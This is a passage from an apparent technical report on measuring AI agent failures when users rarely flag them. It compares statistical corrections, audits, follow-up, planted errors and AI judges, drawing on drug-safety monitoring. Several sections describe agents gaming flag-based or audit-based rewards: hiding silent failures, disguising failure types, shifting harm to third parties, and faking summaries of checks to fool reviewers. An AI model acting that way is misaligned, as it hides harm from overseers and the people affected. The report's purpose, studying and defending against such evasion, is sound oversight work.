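| Bayesian, same response rate for satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Bayesian, one overall quality and two response rates, ignoring topics | 37.1% | 18.7% to 58.6% |
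| Bayesian, two response rates shared by all topics | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Bayesian, two response rates per topic, weak prior beliefs | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
| Bayesian, two response rates per topic, informed prior beliefs | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

Only the last interval contains the true value. In 50 repetitions with new simulated users, the informed version's interval always contained the true value, and the basic version's never did. But the informed intervals were typically 40 percentage points wide, so an operator could rarely use them to tell whether an update had helped.

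The test also favoured the informed version, because the simulator drew satisfied users' response rates evenly from 2% to 12%, and the prior belief was centred on the average of that range, 7%. When the simulated dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the informed version corrected for a bias that didn't exist and was off by 12.5 points, while the plain average was off by only 2.5.

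For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the beliefs from the overall rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. But those rates also depend on quality, so the operator has to begin with a rough guess at the very thing it wants to estimate. They argue that the wide margins absorb an error in the guess. The answer is still sensitive to it:

satisfactory / unsatisfactory = (thumbs-up / thumbs-down) × (dissatisfied response rate / satisfied response rate)

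If dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to give feedback as satisfied users, 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down imply that 67% of answers were satisfactory. If they are 5 times as likely, the same counts imply 80%. Checking which model best predicts the feedback doesn't help much, because the basic and informed versions predicted it almost equally well even though one was 26 points from the truth and the other 8.

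The simulation did not include silent failures, which are a separate problem. Its users always gave a thumbs-down when they responded to a bad answer. Suppose that of 1,000 tasks, 700 succeed, 100 fail obviously and 200 fail silently. The 900 users who think their task went well respond at 2%, giving 18 thumbs-up, and the 100 who noticed a failure respond at 10%, giving 10 thumbs-down. Even an operator that knew both rates exactly would conclude that 90% of the tasks succeeded, when only 70% had. The 90% would be a correct estimate of how many users were satisfied, which is all the method is meant to estimate.

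An operator that collects only complaints has even less information. For each topic, it has only the number of flags from which to estimate at least two unknowns: how often the agent fails and how often users flag those failures.

### Learning from flags and silence

A related method, positive-unlabelled learning, tries to estimate the chance of failure for each task instead of an overall total. A program learns from examples known to belong to a category, in this case failures, and from others that may or may not belong to it. Flagged tasks are the known failures, assuming users don't flag successes, and unflagged tasks may or may not have failed. For Meta's predictor of hearts, by contrast, Han and colleagues treated the absence of a heart as a negative example, labelling messages with a heart 1 and messages without one 0.

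Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that a simple division is enough if every failure has the same flagging chance, *c*. The operator trains a program to predict which tasks users will flag, and then calculates:

P(failure, given the task's features) = P(flag, given the task's features) / c

The formula holds because a flag requires both a failure and a decision to flag it, so the chance of a flag is the chance of failure times *c*. If *c* is 3.6% and a kind of task has a 0.4% chance of being flagged, its chance of failure is about 11%.

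They also found a way to estimate *c* from the flags. If a task's features make it certain that the task failed, its chance of being flagged is *c*, so the average predicted chance of a flag among flagged tasks should be about *c*. In a simulation where 20% of the positive examples had labels, this method gave an estimate of 19.3%.

The method breaks down when users flag some failures more than others. Take four groups of tasks that each fail 20% of the time, but each in only one way. An operator that uses the average flagging chance of 3.6% for all of them gets:

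| How the tasks fail | True chance of failure | Chance of a flag | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously | 20% | 2% | 55% |
| Silently | 20% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| With delayed harm | 20% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| With harm to third parties | 20% | 0% | 0% |

An operator that used these estimates to decide which tasks to inspect would look mostly at the failures it already hears about. Estimating *c* from the flags makes them less accurate, since most flagged failures are obvious. In the running example, even a program that could recognise every failure and its type would estimate *c* at about 8.6% and the total at 2,700 failures instead of 6,500.

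*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) lets the chance of a label vary with an example's features. If a silent failure has a 1% chance of being flagged, a flagged one counts as 100 failures and minus 99 successes. The program subtracts the 99 successes because it starts by counting every unflagged task as a success, including about 99 silent failures like this one.

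If the operator doesn't know the chances of flagging, it needs a further assumption, because few flags about tax work could mean either that the agent is good at tax or that users can't check its tax work. Bekker and colleagues assume that the chance of a label depends on only some of the features that predict the category. They then alternate between estimating the chances and the categories, using the latest estimate of one to update the other. On eight datasets, this generally beat methods that assume an equal chance. Even treating unlabelled examples as negative sometimes beat the equal-chance methods.

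In those tests, though, the program was given the features that affected labelling, and the chances of being labelled ranged from 20% to 80%. An operator who similarly assumed that flagging depends on the user's expertise and not on the subject could be wrong, because Potts and Sudhof found that the visibility of failures also varied with the subject. The features that make a task hard for the agent may also make its mistakes hard for the user to see, in which case the method can't separate the two effects.

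### Reporting a range when the chance is unknown

An operator that doesn't know the flagging chance can still put limits on the number of failures. In 1989 the economist Charles Manski showed that when we see outcomes for only some of a population, we can put limits on the average but can't determine it without further assumptions (*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, 2020). If we assume only that every flag is correct, the running example has between 235 and 100,000 failures. That range is useless for most decisions, but any narrower range depends on assumptions about flagging.

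Limits on the flagging chance narrow it. For example, an operator might be confident of these:

| Type of failure | Flags | Assumed flagging chance | Possible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 200 | 5% to 20% | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Silent | 30 | 0.5% to 2% | 1,500 to 6,000 |
| Delayed harm | 5 | 0.2% to 1% | 500 to 2,500 |
| Harm to third parties | 0 | Possibly 0% | No upper limit from flags |

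The operator could then report a range of 3,000 to 12,500 failures, plus an unknown number of harms to third parties. This range doesn't account for random variation in the flags, so the full range should be somewhat wider, especially for delayed harm.

It is sometimes easier to put a limit on how unequal the chances are than on the chances themselves. Peter Aronow and Donald Lee developed a method for this, and *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) applies it to a mathematics test in Chile. The 847 Aymara students who took the test scored 502 on average, but Miratrix and colleagues wanted to estimate what the average would have been if every Aymara student had taken it. They assumed that no student was more than nine times as likely to take the test as any other. Giving the highest scores up to nine times the weight of the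 lowest, and then the reverse, put the average between 410 and 591.

The same calculation works for the mix of failures. Silent failures account for 30 of the 235 flags, or 13%. If no failure that users ever flag is more than 20 times as likely to draw a flag as another, the highest possible share of silent failures is:

(30 × 20) / (30 × 20 + 205) ≈ 75%

The lowest estimate for the share of silent failures is 0.7%, which comes from giving the other flags the larger weight. If the operator is sure that users flag silent failures less often than other failures, it can rule out any share below 13%. The true share is 50% of the failures that users sometimes flag. The method can't include harms to third parties, because users never flag them and no finite ratio of flagging rates can correct for a rate of zero.

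A single best estimate requires better information about the chance that users flag an error. Public health researchers have the same problem with unreported cases. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) corrects tuberculosis figures in Brazil using prior information about the reporting rate, and finds that the corrected counts are likely to be inaccurate if that information is badly wrong. It describes a validation study as a less subjective source.

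### What a small audit adds

For an agent, a random audit is the equivalent of a validation study. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of the 100,000 tasks and recognise every failure. On average they will find 20 obvious failures, 30 silent ones, 10 delayed harms and 5 harms to third parties. Multiplying each count by 100 gives an estimate of the total for that type.

The 30 silent failures in the audit suggest about 3,000 overall. Users flagged 30, so the chance that a failure gets flagged is about 1%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.6% to 1.7%. This estimate is much more precise than one based on how many of the 30 audited failures were also flagged, because the expected number is only 0.3.

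For silent failures, the operator therefore learns as much from checking 1,000 tasks as it would from the flags on all 100,000 if it already knew the chance of a failure being flagged. For delayed harm, the audit is more informative because it finds 10 cases instead of 5, but only if reviewers can recognise harm that hasn't happened yet. The audit also gives an estimate for harms to third parties, between about 160 and 1,170, which no correction to the flags could provide.

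Between audits, the operator can still use flags to estimate the number of silent failures. If users flag 60 next month and the chance of a silent failure being flagged is still 1%, the operator can estimate 6,000 failures without checking another 1,000 tasks. But if a news story tripled that chance, 3,000 failures would produce 90 flags, and the operator would wrongly estimate 9,000. Publicity, a new feedback form or a change in who uses the agent is therefore a reason to measure the chance again.

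Combining AI judgments with a small human audit can give a more precise estimate of the failure rate than the audit alone. If an AI judge marks 9% of tasks as failed, both overall and in the audited sample, but human reviewers find failures in only 6.5% of the sample, the operator can subtract 2.5 points from the overall figure. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a method of this kind that also learns which tasks humans should check. To reach the same precision, the method needed 10.4% fewer human labels than choosing tasks with equal probability. Concentrating the audit on tasks where the AI judges disagreed worked markedly worse than equal probability.

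### Applying the corrections to a training reward

An operator can also use inverse weights in training. If a flag lowers the reward by 10 for an obvious failure, 100 for a silent one and 200 for a delayed harm, preventing any one of these failures raises the reward by 1 on average. Fixing 800 obvious failures therefore raises it by about 800. Making 1,000 obvious failures silent no longer raises the reward, because 100 flags at 10 points each become 10 flags at 100 points each and the total penalty stays at 1,000.

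Research on unreliable rewards leads to the same weights. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, consider rewards of 0 and 1 that are sometimes wrong. If *a* is the chance that a failure gets a reward of 1, and *b* the chance that a success gets 0, then on average:

observed reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

For silent failures *a* is 0.99, and *b* is 0 if users never flag a success. Solving for the true reward gives 1 for an unflagged task and −99 for a flagged silent failure. Over 100 silent failures, 99 rewards of 1 and one of −99 add up to zero, which is the correct total. Every unflagged task gets 1, so the operator needs to know the failure type only for flagged failures.

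El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from a small set of labelled answers. Correcting for these rates raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming. But for user flags, the multiplier (1 − *a* − *b*) is the flagging chance, which is 0.01 for silent failures. Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, that the correction gets noisier as the multiplier shrinks. In one programming experiment they describe, a multiplier of 0.3, left uncorrected, cut the final score from 20.8 to about 15.

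Batches of 1,000 tasks from the running example show how unstable training could become. A typical batch has two flags about obvious failures, which together add 20 points to the penalty. About one batch in four has a flag about a silent failure, and about one in 20 has a flag about delayed harm, which adds 200 points. The penalty averages 60 points per batch, with a standard deviation of 72. One unusual complaint can therefore outweigh everything else in a batch, and the agent may learn to avoid an irrelevant feature of that task.

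Large weights also make the reward easier to exploit:

- **False flags:** if users wrongly flag one task in 10,000 and the operator classifies these flags as delayed harm, 10 mistakes add the penalty for 2,000 failures that never happened. A few hostile users could do the same on purpose.
- **Misclassified flags:** an agent that makes a silent failure look like an obvious one to whatever program sorts the flags reduces the penalty by 90%.
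- **Outdated weights:** if the agent learns to hide silent failures better, and the flagging chance falls from 1% to 0.5%, the total penalty for them halves although the agent fails just as often.
- **Failures moved out of sight:** turning an obvious failure into a harm to third parties earns as much as fixing it, because nobody will flag it.

The last two are especially serious because the agent itself changes the error rates. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors in a reward mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can stop the model from improving or ruin it. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. They found no test of the noise corrections against errors of this kind. A low average error rate is also weak evidence that training will go well. In an experiment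 in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker that accepted wrong numbers on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but training went worse.

Weights may also have less effect than intended if the operator trains a separate model to predict failures and uses its predictions as the reward. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) gave some training examples up to 256 times the weight of others. The weights affected standard networks early in training, but usually made little difference after enough training. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading effect. Both papers' experiments were on classification, so they don't show that weights lose their effect when applied directly to an agent's reward.

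### Training without treating silence as success

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines weighting with positive-unlabelled learning. It uses a positive signal, which is a user copying an answer. When a user doesn't copy an answer, the method jointly estimates the probability that they disliked it and the probability that they liked it but weren't inclined to copy anything.

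They tested it on three datasets with known ratings, hiding some of the ratings to simulate users who don't respond. The table gives the share of variation in the true ratings that each method's predictions explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence treated as dislike | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Silence treated as dislike, with inverse weights | 6% | 15% | 59% |
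| Wang and colleagues' method | 31% | 52% | 79% |

Inverse weights alone hardly helped, because they left the wrong labels in place. The full method did much better, and language models trained on its rewards also scored higher on safety tests. Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if it correctly estimates what a lack of feedback means, but an operator can't check those estimates from the feedback. They varied the share of liked answers that users copied from 10% to 90%. Even the lowest share is ten times the chance that a user flags a silent failure in the running example. They also assume that users copy only good answers, but users can also copy a wrong answer that looks right.

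Another approach is to learn only from failures. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies checkers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances mean only that they found no fault. Its method makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. The penalty weakens once a rejected answer has become much less likely than it was in the original model. The method also skips any question on which the checker rejected every attempt, because those attempts give no sign of what a better answer would look like.

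After training with the method, the smaller of the two models solved an average of 52.9% of problems on five benchmarks in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% after ordinary training and 46.9% before training. The gains were largest where the checker caught many failures. The case most like user flags was a set of mathematics problems on which the model checked its own answers and caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. On these problems, the method did 0.9 points better than ordinary training with the smaller model and 0.5 points worse with the larger one.

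Training only on flagged failures avoids rewarding the agent for a failure just because nobody complained, but it does very little to discourage these silent failures.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it repairs | What it leaves missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse weighting | The flagging chance for each type of failure | The total and the mix of failures that users sometimes flag | Failures that users never flag; precise figures for rarely flagged types |
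| Reweighting by topic | The topic of every task, and both positive and negative feedback | Over-representation of topics that attract feedback | Differences in response within a topic; silent failures |
| Topic method with informed priors | The same, plus good estimates of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond | Much of the bias from dissatisfied users responding more | Silent failures; a narrow range |
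| Positive-unlabelled learning with an equal chance | Features of every task and the same flagging chance for all failures | The assumption that unflagged tasks succeeded | Most failures of types that users rarely flag |
| Positive-unlabelled learning with varying chances | The chances, or an assumption about which features affect them | Unequal flagging among failures that users sometimes flag | Failures that users never flag |
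| Ranges | Limits on the flagging chances or on their ratio | False precision | A single figure; any upper limit for failures that users may never flag |
| Weights from a random audit | A random sample of tasks and reviewers who recognise failures | Unknown or outdated flagging chances | Failures that reviewers miss; precise figures for rare types |
| Weighted training reward | Correct, up-to-date chances and reliable sorting of flags | The smaller penalty for types that users rarely flag | Any reason to avoid failures that users never flag; stable training when weights are large |
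| Training only on failures | Flags that are nearly always correct | Direct rewards for failures that nobody flagged | Pressure to fix failures that users rarely or never flag |

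## Looking for failures without waiting for a flag

Correcting the flag data cannot reveal harms that nobody flags, so an operator has to look for some failures itself. The most reliable way to start is to check randomly chosen tasks.

### Random audits

In drug safety, the closest equivalent to a random audit is a search through the records of every patient on a ward. For an agent, a computer picks tasks at random from the logs, and reviewers check them without knowing whether the user complained. Reviewers shouldn't swap a confusing task for an easier one, since the agent may fail more often on confusing tasks. The tasks to pick from should also include jobs that were due but never ran, which a log of completed work leaves out.

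If a share *p* of tasks cause a certain harm, the chance that *n* audits miss every case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the operator needs an *n* that satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

In the running example, 500 of 100,000 tasks harm third parties, so *p* is 0.5% and *n* is about 600. This assumes that reviewers recognise the harm when they see it. If they recognise only half of the cases, the operator needs twice as many audits:

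| Share of tasks with the harm | Audits needed if reviewers recognise every case | Audits needed if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

By the same equation, if reviewers find no case of a harm in *n* audits, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) After 600 audits with no cases, the operator can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.5%, but that still allows for almost 500 harms in 100,000 tasks.

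An operator can need many more audits to show that an update reduced failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the overall failure rate from 6.5% to 3.25%, it would have to check about 700 tasks from each version. For a drop to 5.5%, it would need about 8,900 from each.

Audits are slow because agents leave long records. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. Reading that takes about half an hour, so auditing 600 such tasks would take about 300 hours.

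Checking only the final answer is quicker but can miss failures. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly was close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer.

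Operators can find more serious failures with the same number of audits by auditing high-stakes tasks at a higher rate. In the running example, all 500 harms to third parties come from the 10,000 tasks that involve posting online. An even sample of 600 tasks would include about 60 of those posts and three of the harms. If the operator instead audits 300 posts and 300 other tasks, it should find about 15 harms. Each audited post then represents about 33 posts and each other audited task represents 300 tasks, so the estimate is still 500 harms, but its standard error drops from about 290 to about 125. Because fewer of the other tasks are audited, the margin of error for failures in those tasks grows by about a third.

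This works if the operator can identify the risky tasks from something in the log, such as the use of a posting tool. The operator must also keep checking some tasks it considers safe, or it will never learn if it was wrong about them.

### Going back to the same tasks later

A reviewer who checks a task the next day can't see a penalty that will arrive next year. Drug researchers look for delayed harm by choosing patients early and checking on them again at a fixed time.

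In England, researchers have done this since the 1980s with a method called prescription-event monitoring. They use dispensed prescriptions to identify the first 10,000 or so people to take a new drug, then send each patient's family doctor a questionnaire asking what has happened since. Doctors list every significant event in the notes, such as a new diagnosis or a referral to hospital, even if they don't suspect the drug, so no one has to trace the harm to its cause. The main weakness is that doctors return only about half of the questionnaires, or somewhat more if they get a small payment. They may be more likely to reply about patients who had problems, or about those who did well and stayed on the drug.

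The FDA's Sentinel system uses records that already exist, mainly insurance claims, instead of questionnaires. In 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to build such a system. By October 2025, new records were accumulating for 138.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Initiative (2025). Insurers and other partners keep their own data and send back only totals.

Sentinel works well alongside individual reports. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes an example that began with a published case of a baby taking nadolol, a beta blocker, whose blood sugar fell dangerously low. The FDA used Sentinel's insurance records to find out how many children took beta blockers and how often they developed low blood sugar. It then approved new warnings for these drugs.

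However, insurance claims often can't answer the FDA's safety questions. The FDA judged Sentinel's main analysis system insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns between 2016 and 2021, according to a presentation by the Sentinel System (2024). *Six Years of the US Food and Drug Administration's Postmarket Active Risk* (2023) reports that the system was most often insufficient for studying harm to a pregnancy or fetus, followed by cancer and death. It did best with blood clots, which insurance claims record reliably. To fill some of the gaps, the FDA has linked claims to detailed medical records for more than 20 million people.

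Follow-up also has to last long enough to catch problems that emerge late. Of 222 new drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, 32% later had a serious safety warning or left the market, a median of 4.2 years after approval, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*.

An agent's operator could combine the two methods, although the argument for this rests on an analogy with drugs. On the day the agent finishes a task, the operator decides at random whether to follow it up, so that users who later leave still count. It then checks the task again after, say, 30 and 180 days. Where it can, it uses records that don't depend on a reply, such as a reversed payment or a new security scan of old code. Otherwise it asks the user about events, such as whether a supplier has charged them a late fee since March. The user can answer that without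 knowing whether the agent caused the fee. Since some late fees happen anyway, the operator needs a comparison, such as similar invoices that people paid themselves.

Missing replies can distort the measured harm rate. Suppose the operator follows up on 1,000 tasks, 10 of which (1%) caused delayed harm, and half of the unharmed users reply. If 70% of the harmed users reply because they are angry, the harm rate among replies is 1.4%. If only 20% reply because most have left, it is 0.4%. The operator should therefore try harder to reach a random sample of the people who didn't answer.

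The operator also has to keep the records of these tasks for longer than usual, which gives users somewhat less privacy and requires their permission. A check on a fixed date misses any harm that appears later.

### Planting errors on purpose

Audits are a poor way to measure how often users notice failures, because users flag so few of the failures that audits find. In 600 audits of the running example, reviewers would find about 39 failures, and users would have flagged one or two of them. An operator can learn more by planting errors and seeing who catches them. Drug safety has no real counterpart, since nobody may harm patients to see whether their doctors report it. The closest practice in medicine is sending laboratories samples whose contents the sender already knows.

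*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* provides a useful template, although its planted errors were for testing models, not users. A language model made small changes of four kinds to good answers:

- It swapped a cause and its effect.
- It left out an essential detail, for example by turning a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account.
- It replaced a name, number or other key item with a similar but wrong one.
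- It reversed a piece of logic, such as "only if true" to "only if false".

The model also recorded what it had changed and how hard the error would be to spot. Someone still has to check that each change makes the answer wrong. In a manual review, 92% of the altered answers to technical questions were wrong, but only 59% of the altered pieces of creative writing were.

The deleted-accounts example shows why a planted error must never reach real work. The operator should plant errors only in practice tasks or in drafts that the system can't send or run, and only with users who have agreed to take part. It should tell them about each error as soon as they finish the task. It must also keep these tasks out of its training data and its ordinary flag counts.

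Suppose the operator plants 300 silent failures. In the running example, users notice 8% of these and flag 1%, so about 24 people would notice the error and three would flag it. The 95% range is about 5% to 12% for noticing, which is precise enough to be useful, but about 0.2% to 3% for flagging, which is too wide. The operator should therefore give users a fair chance to flag the error, then ask what they noticed before revealing that it was planted.

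People who know that some tasks contain errors will probably check more carefully than usual, so these results are more likely to be too high than too low. They are still useful for comparing two designs, and could show whether a better feedback interface, such as the one Sharma and colleagues built, helps users catch more mistakes.

Planted errors are safest when used to test reviewers, because users never see the errors. If the operator hides 50 known failures among the audits and the reviewers catch 40, they recognise about 80% of failures like these (95% confidence interval 67% to 89%). An observed failure rate of 6.5% then suggests a true rate of about 8%. But planted errors can only test reviewers on kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.

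### Asking people to report

Doctors report more side effects when someone asks them to. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies with about 62,000 participants. An education session, together with a reminder card and a report form, roughly tripled the number of reports across five studies. In one study, adding questions about side effects to the hospital discharge form doubled the number of reports. The reviewers rated both results as low-certainty evidence. They couldn't tell whether letters, emails, financial incentives or a link in patients' electronic records made any difference.

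None of the 15 studies counted false reports. An operator that uses these methods should check a sample of the extra flags, because it could otherwise mistake many false reports for better detection.

In the best-known trial, run in northern Portugal in 2004, Figueiras and colleagues assigned doctors by area either to receive a one-hour visit about reporting adverse drug reactions (1,388 doctors) or to carry on as usual (5,063 doctors). The visits increased reports about tenfold, with a 95% range of four to 28 times (*An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, 2006).

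Before the visits, doctors in the visited group filed only 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctors a year. The visits added about 90 reports to that rate, raising it to roughly one report per doctor every ten years. Even a tenfold increase can therefore leave most side effects unreported.

The visits also changed what doctors reported. Reports of serious reactions rose about sixfold, less than reports as a whole. If we add the increases to the original rates, the share of reports that were serious fell from about 57% to 35%. Someone looking only at that share might have thought the drugs had become safer. Reports of unexpected reactions rose about 30-fold, but this figure is very uncertain (5 to 201 times). This helps a regulator discover new problems, but it makes reports from before and after the visits hard to compare.

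The effect was strongest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for a year. The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *An educational intervention to improve adverse drug reactions reporting* (2006), dates from almost two years after the visits, so it can't show that the researchers had chosen these categories in advance.

When the effect of a campaign to encourage reporting fades, the drop in reports can look like an improvement in the product. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes a campaign of posters, lectures, online training and reminders at one medical centre, with two other centres as the comparison group. Reports rose to 74 times the comparison group's level, then gradually declined. If an operator ran a similar campaign in January and released an update in March, flags would probably fall in April whether or not the update worked.

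To avoid this, an operator can ask only a random tenth of its users for reports each month. In the running example, 100 of the 1,000 users would get the request. They give the agent about 10,000 tasks and would normally send about 24 flags. If they send 70 while the other users keep flagging at their usual rate, the request roughly tripled flagging. The operator should keep the two groups' flags separate when it looks for trends.

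The request may increase flagging more for some failures than for others. Suppose it triples the chance that a user flags an obvious failure but raises the chance for a silent one by only half. If every user got it, flags about obvious failures would rise from 200 to 600 and flags about silent ones from 30 to 45. The share of flags about silent failures would fall from 13% to 7%, even though the agent hadn't changed. Asking "Did you see a problem?" mostly draws flags from people who already saw one. A request that also explains how to check a spreadsheet total might do more for silent failures.

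### Reports from people who don't use the agent

People who don't use an AI agent can still be harmed by it, for example when it posts their phone number online, and they need somewhere to complain. Dai and colleagues propose reporting systems that are open to everyone an AI system affects, including patients whose doctors use it to take notes, or friends and relatives of chatbot users. One of their sample reports is from someone whose partner has been getting replies from a model for two weeks that call the partner a "chosen one". The partner may well be pleased with the conversation and so have no reason to flag it.

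The operator could add a short notice, with a link and a task number, to every message, post or form that the agent submits. The recipient could then trace a mistake to the agent and report it without an account. Opening the Yellow Card scheme to patients was a similar step in medicine. The notice helps with two of the four steps to a flag, tracing and recording. It doesn't help people who never see the message, such as someone whose bank details the agent sent to another company.

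Dai and colleagues also discuss who should collect the reports. The company that runs the agent can look up the logs and fix the problem, but it can also ignore the reports or define its responsibilities too narrowly. The reports could instead go to a hospital or other business that uses the agent, or to a regulator or campaign group. Outsiders know less about the system but can put pressure on the company. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents have access to incident records and arrange an independent review. Without those records, an outside body could collect complaints but would struggle to check them.

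Whoever collects the reports has to analyse them together. The American consumer finance regulator passes complaints on to the banks, and they must respond to each customer. Dai and colleagues found no sign that patterns across the database had led to further enforcement or new laws, although academics have found worrying trends in the data. The American vaccine reporting system, by contrast, is used to look for side effects reported unusually often. Analysis of its reports helped show that the risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men.

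An open channel will attract spam and complaints about the wrong company. It also can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many people the agent affected. Even so, a few credible reports of a harm that users never flag are enough reason to audit more of the kind of task that led to it.

### Can language models do the checking?

Reviewing every task by hand would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so operators will want language models to do most of the reviewing. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* suggests that these models can help a great deal but can't replace users.

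When users complained in real conversations, a large model fixed the problem 89% of the time if it saw the user's comment and 70% if it didn't. For a small model, the rates were 53% and 26%. On planted errors, even a bare statement that the answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, raised the small model's success rate from 49% to about 60% and the large model's from 86% to 90%.

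The researchers also asked a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge pairs of answers. It picked the original answer over a copy with one planted error 97% to 99% of the time. It did much worse when comparing two revisions of a faulty answer, only one of which had fixed the error. When the large model had written the revisions, Gemini picked the fixed one only 55% of the time (it could also declare a tie, so guessing wouldn't give 50%). It did even worse on real conversations, as described earlier. A judge can therefore do almost perfectly on a simple test with planted errors and still be unreliable when the answers differ in many ways.

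Part of the problem was that the judge tended to reward changes in tone or layout, which were more common in revisions made without the user's comment. Revisions made with the comment more often changed the content. The judge's mistakes also overlapped with the limits of the model it was judging. When the large model acted as judge, it was right 88% of the time about errors it could fix unaided and 72% of the time about errors it could fix only with a comment. This is a reason not to rely solely on the model that runs an agent to check the agent's work.

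The result for real conversations is less certain than the others. A language model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem. It agreed well with human reviewers on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). Some of the judge's decisions that were counted as mistakes may therefore have been correct.

Operators can still use such judges to decide which tasks people should look at first, as long as people also check a random sample. That sample shows where each judge goes wrong, and it may not need to be large. In *BaRe-Mem*, Feng, Huang and Poria (2026) studied a model that could consult six others before answering a question. Their method estimates how reliable each of the six is on similar questions and updates the estimate whenever somebody verifies the answers. The model gives more weight to the reliable ones and ignores all six when the method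 predicts it will do better alone.

In one test, the researchers replaced the advisers' answers with convincing wrong ones. One model scored 66.5% alone on a set of harder questions. When all the advice was misleading, it scored 50.6% if it simply read the advice and 68.6% with the new method. Verified answers to about 170 questions, fewer than 1% of the total, were enough for a clear gain, and most of the benefit came long before every answer was verified.

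An operator could use the same idea to learn which AI judge to trust on spreadsheets and which on code, though Feng and colleagues didn't test this. Their questions also had known answers, and many agent tasks don't. Learning which judges are reliable takes less data than finding a rare harm. If a harm affects 0.5% of tasks, a random sample of 170 tasks has a 43% chance of containing no case of it.

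### What to train on and what to hold back

The failures that reviewers find are good training material because they include kinds that users miss. But once the operator rewards the agent for passing an audit, the audit is no longer an independent check, because the agent can raise its reward either by failing less or by failing in ways that reviewers don't recognise. Rewarding the agent for avoiding user flags creates the same problem.

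Keeping some audited tasks out of training prevents the agent from doing well on them just because it has practised them. It doesn't help if the agent has learned a general way to satisfy the reviewers, such as writing a confident summary of checks it never made, because the same reviewers will be fooled on the tasks the operator held back.

The operator should therefore also keep at least one method of finding failures out of training. For example, it could train the agent on what reviewers find in the logs but never on follow-up results or reports from outsiders. If audit results improve but follow-up doesn't find less harm, the agent has probably learned to please the reviewers. Results from planted errors should stay out of training too, because they measure how easily users miss a failure, which an agent shouldn't learn.

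Choosing between versions can bias an audit even without any training. Suppose the operator builds 20 versions that all fail 6.5% of the time and audits 500 tasks from each. By luck alone, the best version will appear to fail only about 4.4% of the time. The operator needs a fresh audit of that version before announcing an improvement.

A team should still act on what it learns from the held-back checks. It can fix the product, add an automatic test or correct the scoring rule, as Cursor did for broken tool calls. It then needs new tasks to find out whether the fix worked.

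### A month of checks for the running example

The table gives one possible plan for the agent with 1,000 users and 100,000 tasks a month. It assumes that an audit takes 20 minutes on average and that reviewers recognise every failure except delayed harm, which the plan leaves to follow-up. The example and all its figures are invented.

| Check | Amount per month | What the operator should expect to find | Staff hours | Use in training? |
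|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit for measurement | 600 tasks | About 33 failures, plus 6 tasks that will cause delayed harm | 200 | No |
| Random audit for training | 400 tasks | About 22 failures | 133 | Yes |
| Extra audit of online posts | 300 posts | About 15 harms to third parties | 100 | No |
| Known failures hidden among the audits | 50 | The share that reviewers recognise | 17 | No |
| Follow-up after 30 and 180 days | 1,000 tasks | Up to 10 delayed harms, or about 5 if half of the users reply | 100 | No |
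| Planted errors in practice tasks | 100 | About 8 that users notice (300 over three months gives a better estimate) | 17 | No |
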